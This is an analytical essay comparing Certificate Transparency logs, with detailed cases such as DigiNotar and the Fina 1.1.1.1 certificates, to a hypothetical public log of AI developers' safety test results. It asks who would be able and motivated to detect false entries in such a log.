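# Who Would Monitor a Public Log of AI Safety Records?

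## How does a public log catch a false record, and who has to read it?

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs in which organisations that issue website security certificates record what they have issued. Anyone can read the logs, and nobody can remove or alter an entry without leaving evidence. Google engineers developed CT after a break-in at a Dutch certificate issuer in 2011. According to *Our Story*, the project's own history, general enforcement began in 2018, when Google's Chrome browser, and then Apple's platforms, started rejecting new certificates without evidence of logging.

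More recently, a handful of writers have proposed tamper-evident records for artificial intelligence. In the fullest version, a developer would enter its safety tests and release decisions in a log that it could not later edit. This would make it hard for the developer to change its account, but would do much less to catch an entry that was false from the start, because the log would preserve false entries along with true ones. CT handles this problem partly because domain owners have a reason to look for certificates issued for their domains. An AI developer's test results don't contain names that belong to other people, so it is unclear who would read them closely enough to catch a false one.

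### Certificates and the DigiNotar breach

When someone opens a website over HTTPS, the browser and the site encrypt their traffic. The site hands out a public key that matches a private key it holds, and the browser must check that this public key belongs to the site in the address bar and not to an eavesdropper in between. It does this using a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority (CA) ties a domain name to a public key. A CA is an organisation that browsers trust to certify who controls a domain name. Browsers come with a list of trusted CAs and accept any certificate that traces back to one of them.

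Ben Laurie, one of CT's designers at Google, wrote in *Certificate Transparency* (2014) that the list included several hundred trusted parties. Any of them can vouch for any domain, so a site owner who chooses a careful CA can still be harmed by a careless one's mistakes.

The breach of DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, showed how badly this could go. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs what happened. An intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it could find, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, a summary by ENISA, the EU's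 cybersecurity agency, puts this failure first among its criticisms.

One of the certificates that DigiNotar had missed covered every Google subdomain, and for weeks someone used it to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and treated the figure as a very rough guide to the number of people. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the first known public mention came from an Iranian user who posted on a Google forum that Chrome had warned of a problem with the certificate. Chrome probably gave the warning because it had built-in lists of the right certificates for some sites, a technique known as pinning. Laurie later explained that pinning could not protect the whole web because a site that lost its key had to ask Chrome's makers to change the list by hand.

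DigiNotar's own records were little help to the investigators. The CA servers stored their logs locally, where the intruder had control, and someone had tampered with the files, so investigators could not rely on a log that showed nothing wrong. The serial number of the Google certificate did not appear in the CA's records. Fox-IT listed 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

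Google could have recognised the false certificate immediately, because it had never requested it. But DigiNotar held the only official record of issuance, and only the victims received the certificate itself. Certificate Transparency is designed to make such certificates visible to the people who can recognise them.

### How a certificate travels from issuer to log to browser

The Certificate Transparency project's website describes the route, which in outline runs as follows:

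1. A domain owner asks a CA for a certificate and proves control of the domain, for instance by placing a random value in the domain's public address records.
2. The CA draws up a precertificate. This contains everything that the final certificate will contain, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs. Each log's server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
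4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the domain owner.
5. Whenever a browser connects, the website's server presents the certificate with its timestamps, and the browser checks both.

Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from at least two logs if a certificate lasts 180 days or less, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the timestamps must come from different log operators. A customer's website does not work in Chrome if its certificate doesn't meet these requirements, so CAs have a strong commercial reason to log what they issue. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, a security vendor's guide, Chrome's rules for CAs have also directly required them since June 2026 to log certificates before issuing them.

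The timestamp is a compromise, since it is only the operator's promise to log the certificate. Google's engineers first wanted each certificate to carry proof that it was already in a log. But a dependable log runs on machines in several places, which have to agree on the order of entries before the operator can produce that proof. Laurie writes that this might take hours or even days when networks fail, and that CAs would not accept the delay. An operator can issue a promise in a fraction of a second, but can also break it. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that a CA and two log operators could in theory collude on a certificate that has valid timestamps but appears in no log. AI developers would have less excuse for relying on a promise, since a company that has spent months training a model can wait a few hours for proof.

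### Four ways to check a log

People who speak of "verifying" a log may mean quite different things. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for engineers who build such systems, separates four checks:

- **Inclusion:** a given entry is in the log.
- **Growth:** the log has only ever added entries, so that today's version contains all of yesterday's.
- **Sameness:** every reader sees the same entries.
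- **Honesty:** the entries themselves contain no evidence of wrongdoing.

Cryptography takes care of inclusion and growth through a structure called a Merkle tree. It depends on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Suppose that a log holds four entries with fingerprints h1, h2, h3 and h4. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results together:

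root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )

The operator signs the root. A change to any entry would change its fingerprint, then the hash above it, then the root, and the signature would no longer match. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator needs to supply only h4 and H(h1, h2). The reader computes h3 from the entry, combines it with these two values and checks whether the result equals the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows because each doubling of the log adds only one hash, so a log of a billion entries needs about thirty. A similar list of hashes connects yesterday's root to today's and proves that the operator has not dropped or rewritten any of yesterday's entries.

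It takes more than one reader to check that a log looks the same to everyone. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, each internally consistent, and show one to browsers and the other to domain owners. Readers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received, since two conflicting roots signed by the operator prove that it has misbehaved. At least one operator has produced conflicting versions by accident. In 2016 outsiders discovered that Izenpe, a Spanish CA that also ran a log, had done so by reusing the log's signing key for testing. Izenpe lost its place as a log operator. Google now tests logs continually. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* rules for log operators, these tests cover whether a log is append-only and whether it looks the same from every point of view.

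A log auditor is a program that makes these checks. It doesn't need to interpret the entries, and if enough auditors are running, nobody has to trust the log's operator.

"Lies can also be recorded in logs", according to the transparency.dev guide, and a proof of inclusion shows only that a statement was logged, not that it is true. The guide compares a log to the security cameras in a shop. Staff can stop a thief at the door if someone is watching the screens, but otherwise the theft is discovered at the next stock count, and the footage helps only to work out when it happened. A log therefore needs monitors, which are people, organisations or programs that read the entries and look for false or rule-breaking ones. A careful monitor has to download the whole log, even to check one name, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned every match.

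Who can monitor a log depends on what it contains. The Go programming language team keeps a log that pairs each version of a software package with a fingerprint. Anyone can check it, since the only error to look for is one version with two fingerprints. The log for USB Armory, a small security device, links the device's software to its published source code, so anyone willing to rebuild the software can compare the results. Certificates are harder to check because outsiders can spot only some faults, such as a forbidden setting or a false date. CT records helped show that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates. But a certificate that a CA has issued to an impostor may be correctly formed, and according to transparency.dev, only the domain owner can tell that it is false.

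This arrangement demands a lot of domain owners, and they do not always do their part. But the knowledge they need is easy to get, because an owner only has to know which certificates it requested.

### Claimants, believers, verifiers and arbiters

Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for widely used open-source log software, divides the work in any such system among four roles. A claimant makes a claim. A believer relies on the claim and acts in a way it would not if it knew the claim was false. A verifier can tell whether the claim is true. An arbiter hears about false claims from the verifier and does something about them. One party may play more than one role, and some roles may have to be shared.

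For certificates, the claimant is the CA, which claims in effect that it is authorised to certify a particular key for a particular domain. The believer is the browser, which goes ahead with the connection. The verifier is the domain owner. The arbiter is the browser vendor, such as Google or Apple, which can remove a CA from its trusted list. Vendors have used that power even against large firms. After CT records showed that Symantec had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, all the major platforms stopped trusting it.

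Browsers connect first, and domain owners check the log afterwards, if they check it at all. Trillian's documentation calls this "trust but verify". CT cannot stop a CA from issuing a bad certificate, but it can shorten how long the certificate does harm, though only if the verifier is quick and the arbiter is willing to act.

The model also sets conditions on the claims. The claimant must sign its statement so that it cannot later disown it. A reader must be able to work out the claim from the statement without extra context. The claim must be falsifiable, and if it combines several smaller claims, the system needs verifiers for each one.

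An honest claimant can still publish a false record. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists software bugs and human error among the causes of false claims, alongside greed, disloyal staff, outside coercion and stolen keys. DigiNotar's false certificates came from a break-in. An AI developer could publish a false test result because a script failed and nobody noticed.

### What an AI safety log would contain

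An AI safety log, in the sense used here, is a hypothetical public append-only log of a developer's evaluation results, risk determinations, approvals and policy changes. A typical entry might read:

> Model M was tested for capability C, scored below threshold T, and was approved for release by officer O on date D.

C might be the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and T the level of that ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards.

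As of late 2026, no developer or regulator appears to run a public log of AI safety records. Transparency.dev mentions "AI model transparency" among the current uses of log technology, alongside logs of software releases. But evidence that a model file is the one its maker released does not show that the model is safe.

The closest public equivalents are safety frameworks and system cards. Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers also commonly publish a system card with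 a new model, which reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. Roughly, the framework supplies C and T, and the system card supplies M and the score.

Neither the framework nor the system card is append-only. A framework usually sits on the company's own website, where the company can replace it, and undisclosed replacement is enough of a worry that *Silent Revision* (2026) is about measuring it. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, a proposal for legislation, would keep the framework on a site the developer maintains, allow redactions, and have the developer certify its own compliance. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay by someone involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, argues that system cards have a further weakness, because outsiders cannot confirm that the system tested was the one on sale or that the published test transcript is complete.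 It proposes giving each released model a fingerprint and recording the whole test run in tamper-proof form, which would be closer to an AI safety log than anything now in use.

Other proposals partly overlap with a public log of safety records. *AI Model Registries* (2024) would have governments collect developers' evaluation results along with basic facts about each model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests append-only ledgers for the decisions of AI agents, but not for those of the companies that build them. *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure* suggests that auditors could issue tamper-evident certificates containing evaluation results.

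The public may be losing access to some of the relevant information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes the same complaint about the White House's voluntary framework for evaluating models, because the government does not publish the results.

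An AI safety log would also start without the browser requirement that makes Certificate Transparency logs complete. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so a certificate authority gains little by hiding one. Nothing similar blocks a model whose developer ran ten tests and logged only the nine that went well. Kamimura's draft standard for logging the requests that AI systems refuse has a similar limit. Kamimura acknowledges that it lets outsiders audit the refusals a company logs but cannot prove that the company logged them all.

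Filling in the four roles for the sample entry gives this:

| Role | Website certificates | AI safety log |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | AI developer |
| Believer | Web browser | Customers, and officials who rely on the result |
| Verifier | Domain owner | |
| Arbiter | Browser vendor | Possibly a regulator, a court or a large customer |

It is uncertain who the arbiter would be, but whoever enforces the rules in California and the EU on model evaluation, risk management and incident reporting could in principle act on a proven falsehood. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, describes these rules.

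No one fills the verifier's role because the sample entry combines several claims that require different knowledge to check. Any reader could compare date D with the day the model went on sale and, if the developer had also logged its framework, check that T was the threshold in force on D. Officer O would know whether O had approved the release. But the safety of the release depends on the claim that model M scored below the threshold on a fair test of capability C, and nobody outside the company knows whether that is true in the way that Google knew it had never asked DigiNotar for a certificate.

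## How well do readers of the certificate logs do their job?

Google would have recognised the false DigiNotar certificate immediately, but domain owners can only spot false certificates in a log if they check it. In 2025 it emerged that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had failed to notice unauthorised certificates for one of its best-known services for a year and a half. Few owners were better placed to notice, since Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and alerts its customers to new certificates for their domains.

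### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare operates a public DNS resolver, which converts domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Millions of devices rely on it, many of them at the address 1.1.1.1. Most certificates cover domain names, but a device can't look up a name until it has a resolver, so a certificate for an encrypted resolver has to cover its numerical address. Someone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could divert a user's traffic might read the user's lookups and return false answers.

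According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates looked odd because at least one named a fictional organisation, "TEST D.D.", and they also covered domains such as test1.hr and testssl.hr, most of them unregistered. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it had to take Fina's word that the private keys had never left Fina's control.

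Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before any outsider complained, five of them within about half an hour of issue. Fina's staff apparently treated the certificates as disposable and kept making new ones. The other three were still valid at the start of September 2025, and the oldest had been issued 100 days earlier.

On 1 September someone posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. The right team reacted only on 3 September, when it saw a message on a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The team declared an incident 69 minutes later, almost 55 hours after the Hacker News post and more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

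Cloudflare admitted to three failures in its monitoring. Its alert system ignored certificates for IP addresses. Its filtering was too weak for a company with so many names, and staff could not keep up with the alerts by hand. Because so many alerts were irrelevant, it had never turned them on for all its domains. Cloudflare had the data and skills and knew which certificates it had requested, but it had no way to get the few important entries to someone who would act on them.

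The detection also depended on luck, as Cloudflare acknowledged by calling it "a lucky one". Unlike browsers, most DNS software does not check whether a certificate has been logged, so Fina could have kept these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked with that software.

Microsoft had not acted either. Windows trusted Fina by default, whereas Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's platforms did not. ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services* criticised Microsoft for letting Windows and its Edge browser trust the certificates for months. Microsoft began to block them about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Perincic wrote in Fina's preliminary report to Mozilla, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, that Fina had heard about the problem from its contact at Microsoft, though Cloudflare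 had also written to Fina directly. Cloudflare could tell that the certificates were false and Microsoft could block them, but both had needed someone else to point them out.

Ryan Hurst, a certificate specialist who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk (2025), counted about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina unit that issued the bad ones, few enough for one person to read in a day. He argued that if Microsoft wants to trust more CAs than its rivals do, it should pay for the staff and software to watch them. Hurst also faulted the firms that audit CAs. They check only a small sample, which the CA may choose itself, but he thought at least one of the bad certificates should have turned up over enough audits.

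An owner's incentive to watch may also be weaker than it seems. A news article reposted by aggregoctt argued that the millions of Windows users who relied on 1.1.1.1 were the ones at risk, and that Cloudflare was not the victim. Cloudflare risked some damage to its reputation, while the users risked their privacy and couldn't realistically monitor a log themselves.

Some owners have done better. The Hacker News (2016), a trade publication, reported that Facebook's own monitoring tool had found duplicate certificates for some of Facebook's domains, and that the company revoked them immediately. But Facebook and Cloudflare are both unusually capable, so their cases are weak evidence of how closely an ordinary business watches the logs.

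### What turned up once people were looking

Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) was the message that Cloudflare's team finally noticed. Youfu Zhang did not know what Cloudflare had requested, but reasoned that Cloudflare operated the famous address 1.1.1.1 and that whoever had applied for these certificates was "highly unlikely" to have shown control over it. The message listed the three certificates that were still valid, with links to two public search services, and cited the industry rule and the clause of Fina's own policy that they appeared to break. Later that day a Cloudflare engineer confirmed that Fina had not had permission.

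Other people then started to search the certificates Fina had issued. On 4 September Andrew Ayer, a developer who writes about certificate logs, reported that Christopher Kunz had found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address registered to Oracle, and had noticed that Fina gave the wrong reason code when it revoked the 1.1.1.1 certificates. Within 15 minutes list member Watson Ladd had added two more suspicious certificates, one of them from a different CA. About 20 minutes later a poster called Wayne said that a full list of Fina's errors would keep everyone there "for a while", and reported that a single database query had found Fina certificates for private network addresses, for names with no top-level domain such as .hr or .com, and for names that contained spaces or an underscore.

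Some of these faults had presumably been in the logs for a long time. Anyone with a reason to look at Fina could have found them, and the 1.1.1.1 certificates provided that reason. Many more certificates had numerical addresses in the wrong field, but Wayne was "not checking ownership of every issued cert". A query can find a malformed name in seconds, but someone has to investigate each address separately to find out whether its owner had asked for a certificate.

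### Why most owners leave the reading to someone else

text/plain's *Fight Phish with Facebook (and Certificate Transparency)* (2018) describes the problem from a domain owner's side. Its author liked to look up his own domain in a free search tool, but to gain any security he would have had to keep doing so, and "who's got time for that?" He signed up for Facebook's free email alerts instead.

Monitoring the logs independently would have required large downloads as well as time. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that in 2018 a domain owner who wanted to see nearly every certificate that Chrome would accept had to follow at least nine logs. Together these grew by five million records a day, or about 28 gigabytes, because they included every certificate on the web and not just the owner's. An extended version of the study by Li, Lin and colleagues,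 *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021), put the growth at more than seven million records a day by 2020. A small business has no reason to download all of this to check one name, so it has to trust a service that does.

### How much the monitoring services miss

Li and colleagues tested whether that trust was justified. They identified 88 logs and chose five services that let people search for certificates by domain. In each service, they looked up the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 drawn at random from the rest of the top million. The searches returned about three million records, including duplicates. Nobody has a complete list of the certificates for a given site, so the researchers pooled the results from all five services and compared each service with the pool.

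| Service | Certificates missing, 1,000 most popular sites | Certificates missing, less popular sites (range across five bands of popularity) |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.1–1.0% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.3–3.9% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 5.0–12.9% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.4–10.5% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7–22.2% |

The range of 12.6% to 52.3% that later work quotes applies only to the most popular sites, which had hundreds of certificates each. Ordinary sites did much better if their owners had picked the right service. The causes were mostly mundane. crt.sh had a backlog in which some certificates had waited for over a year, Google's service mishandled precertificates, and Censys had lost some records while moving its data. SSLMate's figure is high partly because it deliberately refused searches for four domains that hosting companies use for their customers, such as amazonaws.com, apparently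 to protect those customers' privacy.

The pool may have been incomplete, in which case the true gaps were larger. A smaller experiment avoided this problem because the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and so knew what each service should find. Four of the services returned all 102 within eight hours of logging. Facebook's service was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

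Sun, Lin and colleagues, in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), queried six services about 3,996 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020. The searches produced 964,050 distinct certificates. Depending on the service, between 8.4% and 65.7% of these were missing from the results on at least one day when they should have appeared. Many of the gaps were only delays. Nearly all late certificates had appeared within two days at Google and SSLMate, six at crt.sh and 15 at Censys, but at the service run by the CA Entrust, delays reached 34 days or more. By the end, crt.sh and SSLMate had returned every certificate at least once, while Entrust's service had returned fewer than half.

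Sun and colleagues identified 14 likely flaws in design or implementation, some of which an attacker could have used. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although domain names are not. An attacker who obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have impersonated the real site, and an owner who searched for the name as it is normally typed would not have seen the certificate. Google's service lost many certificates with a lifetime under 91 days.

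The companies' replies suggest how seriously they took the job. Facebook took almost ten months to fix a fault that dropped results between pages, and it did so by limiting each search to the 10,000 oldest results. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates. Entrust did not reply. Google fixed one bug but said that its service was not a "monitor" as the CT standard defines it, and that nobody should use it for deep security analysis. Domain owners who had been using it that way may not have known this.

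Neither study shows that an owner missed a fraudulent certificate because of these gaps. Both tested searches, but many owners rely on automatic alerts, which might work better or worse. Still, the studies reveal a weakness in the design. Sun and colleagues point out that browsers and domain owners check certificates for their own protection, and log auditors check the logs, but nobody had the task of checking the monitoring services. They propose a program called a watcher, which sends the same query to several services and reports any differences in the results. In their trial, this took less than three minutes per domain.

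### The state of monitoring in 2026

Two of the twelve services that Sun and colleagues list had stopped by the time they published. CT-Observatory closed in September 2018, and Google's service had also ended. Five of the remaining ten offered only alerts, with no search. The measurements date from 2018 to 2022, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular service today, though nothing has forced the services to become complete.

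Let's Encrypt, a free CA that runs its own logs, has also been moving to a newer log format. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would stop writing to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. A monitoring service that had not adapted its software by then would have missed new entries in Let's Encrypt's logs, although it might still have found the same certificates elsewhere.

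Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. According to Unmitigated Risk, the maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029. A site that renews only when it has to will then need roughly four times as many certificates, and monitors will have to read them all. Let's Encrypt already issues certificates for numerical addresses that last about six days. A service as slow as Censys or crt.sh was in 2020 might show an owner such a certificate only after it had expired. But an expired certificate does little harm, so short lifetimes are partly a substitute for good monitoring. Hurst notes that a rule requiring short lifetimes for numerical addresses would have cut the exposure in the 1.1.1.1 case from months to days, even if nobody had been watching.

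During the incident, Cloudflare relied on crt.sh to find out what Fina had issued. It has since promised better alerts and its own search page.

### Readers with no domain at stake

The people who exposed Fina did not own 1.1.1.1. An AI safety log would have to depend mostly on outsiders like them, so it matters who such readers are and what they tend to catch.

Some readers are researchers who write software to check certificates against the technical rules. Sun and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues (2018) with one such program, ZLint, which identified errors in certificates from hundreds of CAs. Barenghi and colleagues found syntax errors in 21.5% of certificates. Issuers can run similar checks on themselves. In 2025 Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's certificate issuer, reused a 2020 template that no longer met its policy, and a check after issuance flagged 784 certificates that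 lacked a required field. Domain owners would have had little reason to notice the error, since the certificates could have gone to the right people.

Monitoring companies also download the logs, to sell searches and alerts. Ayer mentions on his blog, agwa.name, that services such as Cert Spotter also help customers track when their certificates will expire, which gives owners an everyday reason to subscribe to a service that might one day catch a fraud. The free service crt.sh belongs to Sectigo, which is itself a large CA. Zhang's report linked to both crt.sh and Censys, and Wayne's query ran on Censys. The volunteers on the Mozilla list could work quickly because companies had already collected and indexed the logs.

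Browser root programs, the teams that decide which CAs a browser or operating system trusts, vary in how closely they read the logs. Microsoft's was passive in the Fina case. Mozilla's had never trusted Fina, but its representative welcomed the discussion and urged Fina to file a formal incident report, which Fina did. Because root programs can drop a CA, CAs also have some reason to take a volunteer's email seriously.

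The volunteers may be the least expected part of the system. In Unmitigated Risk's *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?*, about a different CA's mistake, Hurst writes that the web relies on the logs and "a dedicated community of people" who watch what CAs issue. In 2018, when hardly anyone was checking the logs themselves for tampering, Ayer argued in agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* that CT had already cleaned up the CA industry. If he is right, the benefit came from people reading certificates and complaining about them.

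This record weakens the claim that a log needs owners, at least where the errors are careless. Anyone can see that a public certificate should not cover a private network address. Zhang was also right about 1.1.1.1 without inside knowledge, and did better than the owner. Outsiders can sometimes recognise a false entry because it is implausible, even when it breaks no formatting rule.

Fina's false certificates were about as easy to notice as false certificates get. They covered one of the best-known addresses on the internet, alongside names like test1.hr, yet no warning reached anyone who acted on it until September 2025. Nobody can count the false certificates that everyone missed, so a list of the volunteers' successes doesn't show how often they succeed.

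A careful attacker would leave log readers far fewer clues. Suppose an intruder tricks a well-run CA into issuing a certificate for the website of a regional hospital that already uses that CA. The certificate would pass every check in ZLint and would look like an ordinary renewal to a volunteer who came across it. Only the hospital could tell that it had never asked for the certificate, and only if its monitoring service found the entry and someone read the alert.

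## What does a domain owner have that a reader of AI safety records would lack?

The hospital in that example has four advantages over a volunteer who happens to see the certificate. It knows which certificates it ordered. It would suffer if an impostor used a false one. It can search the logs for only its own name. If it complains, browser vendors can punish the CA.

Readers of an AI safety log could probably do without the searchable name, because the log might be short enough to read in full. Governments or large customers might act on complaints. It is much harder to find someone who can tell that an entry is false and who would lose enough from false entries to look for them.

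### Who can tell that an entry is false

Google TrustFabric's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a set of exercises for people who build logs, has designers list every way an entry could be bad and name someone who could recognise each. The worked example is PhoneCo, a fictional phone maker that logs its software updates. If a thief stole PhoneCo's signing key and logged an update, only PhoneCo could say for certain that the update was not its own. Anyone could spot two updates with the same version number. If PhoneCo itself put malware in an update, an outside security firm might find it, but the work is slow and firms would inspect only some versions.

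Existing logs differ in much the same way, as the examples from transparency.dev show:

| Log | What an entry claims | Who can tell if it is false | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | The CA had authority to certify this key for this domain | The domain owner | A list of the certificates it requested |
| Sigstore, for signatures on software | The owner of this identity made this signature | That owner | A list of what it has signed |
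| Go checksum database | This version of a package has this fingerprint and no other | Anyone | The log itself |
| USB Armory | This source code produces this program | Anyone | The code, the build tools and some computer time |

A Sigstore user who checks the log for signatures made in their name is both claimant and verifier, as Trillian's documentation notes. Checking protects the user against a thief who signs in their name, but it doesn't protect anyone else against a dishonest user. An AI developer could likewise watch for entries an intruder made in its name, but outsiders would have to catch the developer's own false entries.

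The claims in the sample entry about model M divide up in a similar way:

| Claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The developer logged the approval before the release | Anyone who knows the release date |
| T was the developer's threshold on date D | Anyone, if the developer also logs its safety framework |
| Officer O approved the release | O, and colleagues who can see the internal records |
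| The developer tested the same model that it released | Someone who can compare the two files or their fingerprints |
| Model M scored below T | Someone with access to the model and the test |
| The test was a fair measure of capability C | Specialists in C who can see the questions and answers, and who may disagree |
| The developer left out no worse results | Insiders |

The claims that anyone can check are mostly about paperwork. A skilled outsider could investigate the claim about the score at some expense, as with PhoneCo's malware. But a security firm can get a copy of PhoneCo's update, whereas an outsider often can't get a copy of the model. If C is the ability to help someone make a weapon, the developer also has good reason to keep the test questions secret.

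Officer O comes closest to a domain owner. O is named in the entry, could set up an alert for that name, and knows whether the approval was real. But O works for the developer, so an alert would mainly catch a colleague or intruder who had used O's name without permission. If the developer also named its outside testers in the log, an independent testing institute could search for its own name and check whether the developer had misreported its findings. It could not do this for tests it had no part in.

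Even someone with full access to the model might not be able to show that a logged score was false. Language models give varying answers, and their scores depend on the prompts, tools and time that testers give them. Suppose the developer logged a score of 31% against a threshold of 40%, and an outsider later got 46%. The developer may have lied, or the outsider may have been better at drawing out what the model could do. An entry that specified the exact test and settings would be easier to refute, but it would cover only one result under those conditions.

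Missing results are even harder to detect. Trillian's documentation illustrates compound claims with a number that is supposed to be both prime and unique to its recipient. The recipient can test whether the number is prime, but would have to see everyone else's numbers to know that it is unique. Similarly, a reader would have to see every test the developer ran to know that the developer had logged the worst result.

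### A name to search for

CT logs grow by millions of records a day, but a search for the hospital's name returns only a handful. Customers of model M could search an AI safety log for M. People the model might harm would have nothing to search for, because the log would not list them.

This may matter less because the log could be small. If twenty developers each released ten models a year and logged twenty entries for each model, the log would grow by 4,000 entries a year, or about eleven a day, which one person could skim. A reader could also keep a full copy instead of relying on a search service that might leave out the bad entries.

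Most of the work would be judging the entries. The hospital can compare a certificate with its own list in seconds, while a biologist might need days to decide whether a test supports the developer's conclusion. Better search tools would do little to shorten that review.

### Someone who will act on a complaint

When a domain owner complains, the harshest thing browser vendors can do is drop the CA. According to Google TrustFabric, they can also require a security audit, or make the CA change its signing keys and reissue all its certificates.

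In *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, Hicks (2023) doubts that other logs can copy this arrangement. Google designed CT, makes the dominant browser and runs some of the logs, so it has the motive and the means to keep the system working. The designers of other logs often don't run them, and may lack the resources or influence to make them succeed.

Sigsum's *Use-case specific claimant models* describes a weaker arrangement for publishers whose software others can rebuild from source code. Anyone interested can check the publisher's claim, but no official arbiter exists, and a publisher caught in a false claim risks only its reputation. An AI safety log with no legal backing would start from roughly this position. The risk to reputation may also deter false claims less in AI testing than in software, because a developer can dispute an outsider's test score for months, while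 a mismatch between two software fingerprints is clear.

Any arbiter would need evidence it can use. Hicks points out that a court, for instance, may want to know how someone collected and stored the data before admitting it. Disclosure can do harm if it replaces other checks. Hicks cites research by Ferry and Eckersley on English local authorities, which had to publish datasets after the government abolished their formal audits. Accountability weakened because the public got figures with little context and had no auditor to interpret them.

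Some customers could manage without an arbiter by waiting until someone has checked a claim before acting on it. Trillian's documentation calls this strategy "verify before use", whereas browsers trust first. A hospital that wanted to buy an AI system could wait a few weeks for an independent tester to confirm the result, and the developer would lose the sale if the tester could not confirm it. But this doesn't protect people who never buy the system and could still be harmed by it.

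### Something to lose

A false certificate for the hospital's website threatens the hospital's own patients and reputation, and the hospital can expect that nobody else will catch it. A false entry about model M could endanger almost anyone. Each person would benefit if someone else exposed it, so each has a reason to leave the reading to others.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of supplying a good that all their members share. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) quotes his argument and gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One phone call to report it would help every driver, but each may assume that another has already called.

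*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. Applied to a log, the game has n parties who each decide separately whether to read an entry. Reading lowers a party's payoff by c. If at least one party reads the entry, they discover that it is false and all n parties gain v. A party that reads therefore ends up with v − c, while a party that doesn't read gets v if someone else does and nothing otherwise.

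Suppose first that c is smaller than v, and that every party fails to read with the same probability q. A party that doesn't read gets v unless the other n − 1 parties also fail to read, so on average it gets v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). The parties are in equilibrium when this equals the v − c that they would get by reading:

v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody reads is qⁿ, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). If reading costs a tenth of what detection is worth to each party, the results are:

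| Parties | Chance that each one reads | Chance that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding potential readers slightly raises the chance that nobody reads, because each party relies more on the others. As the group grows, that chance approaches c/v, which is 10% here and would be 50% if the burden of reading were half the value of detection.

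A log that goes unread a tenth of the time might still be useful. But if v is smaller than c, no party gains by reading the log, so nobody reads it, however many people would benefit. Suppose that exposing a false entry would be worth $1 million to the public, spread evenly over 100,000 people, and that checking the entry costs $1,000. Each person would gain only $10, so none of them would pay for the check, although together they would gain a thousand times its cost. For the general public, an AI safety log is probably closer to this example than to the cases in the table.

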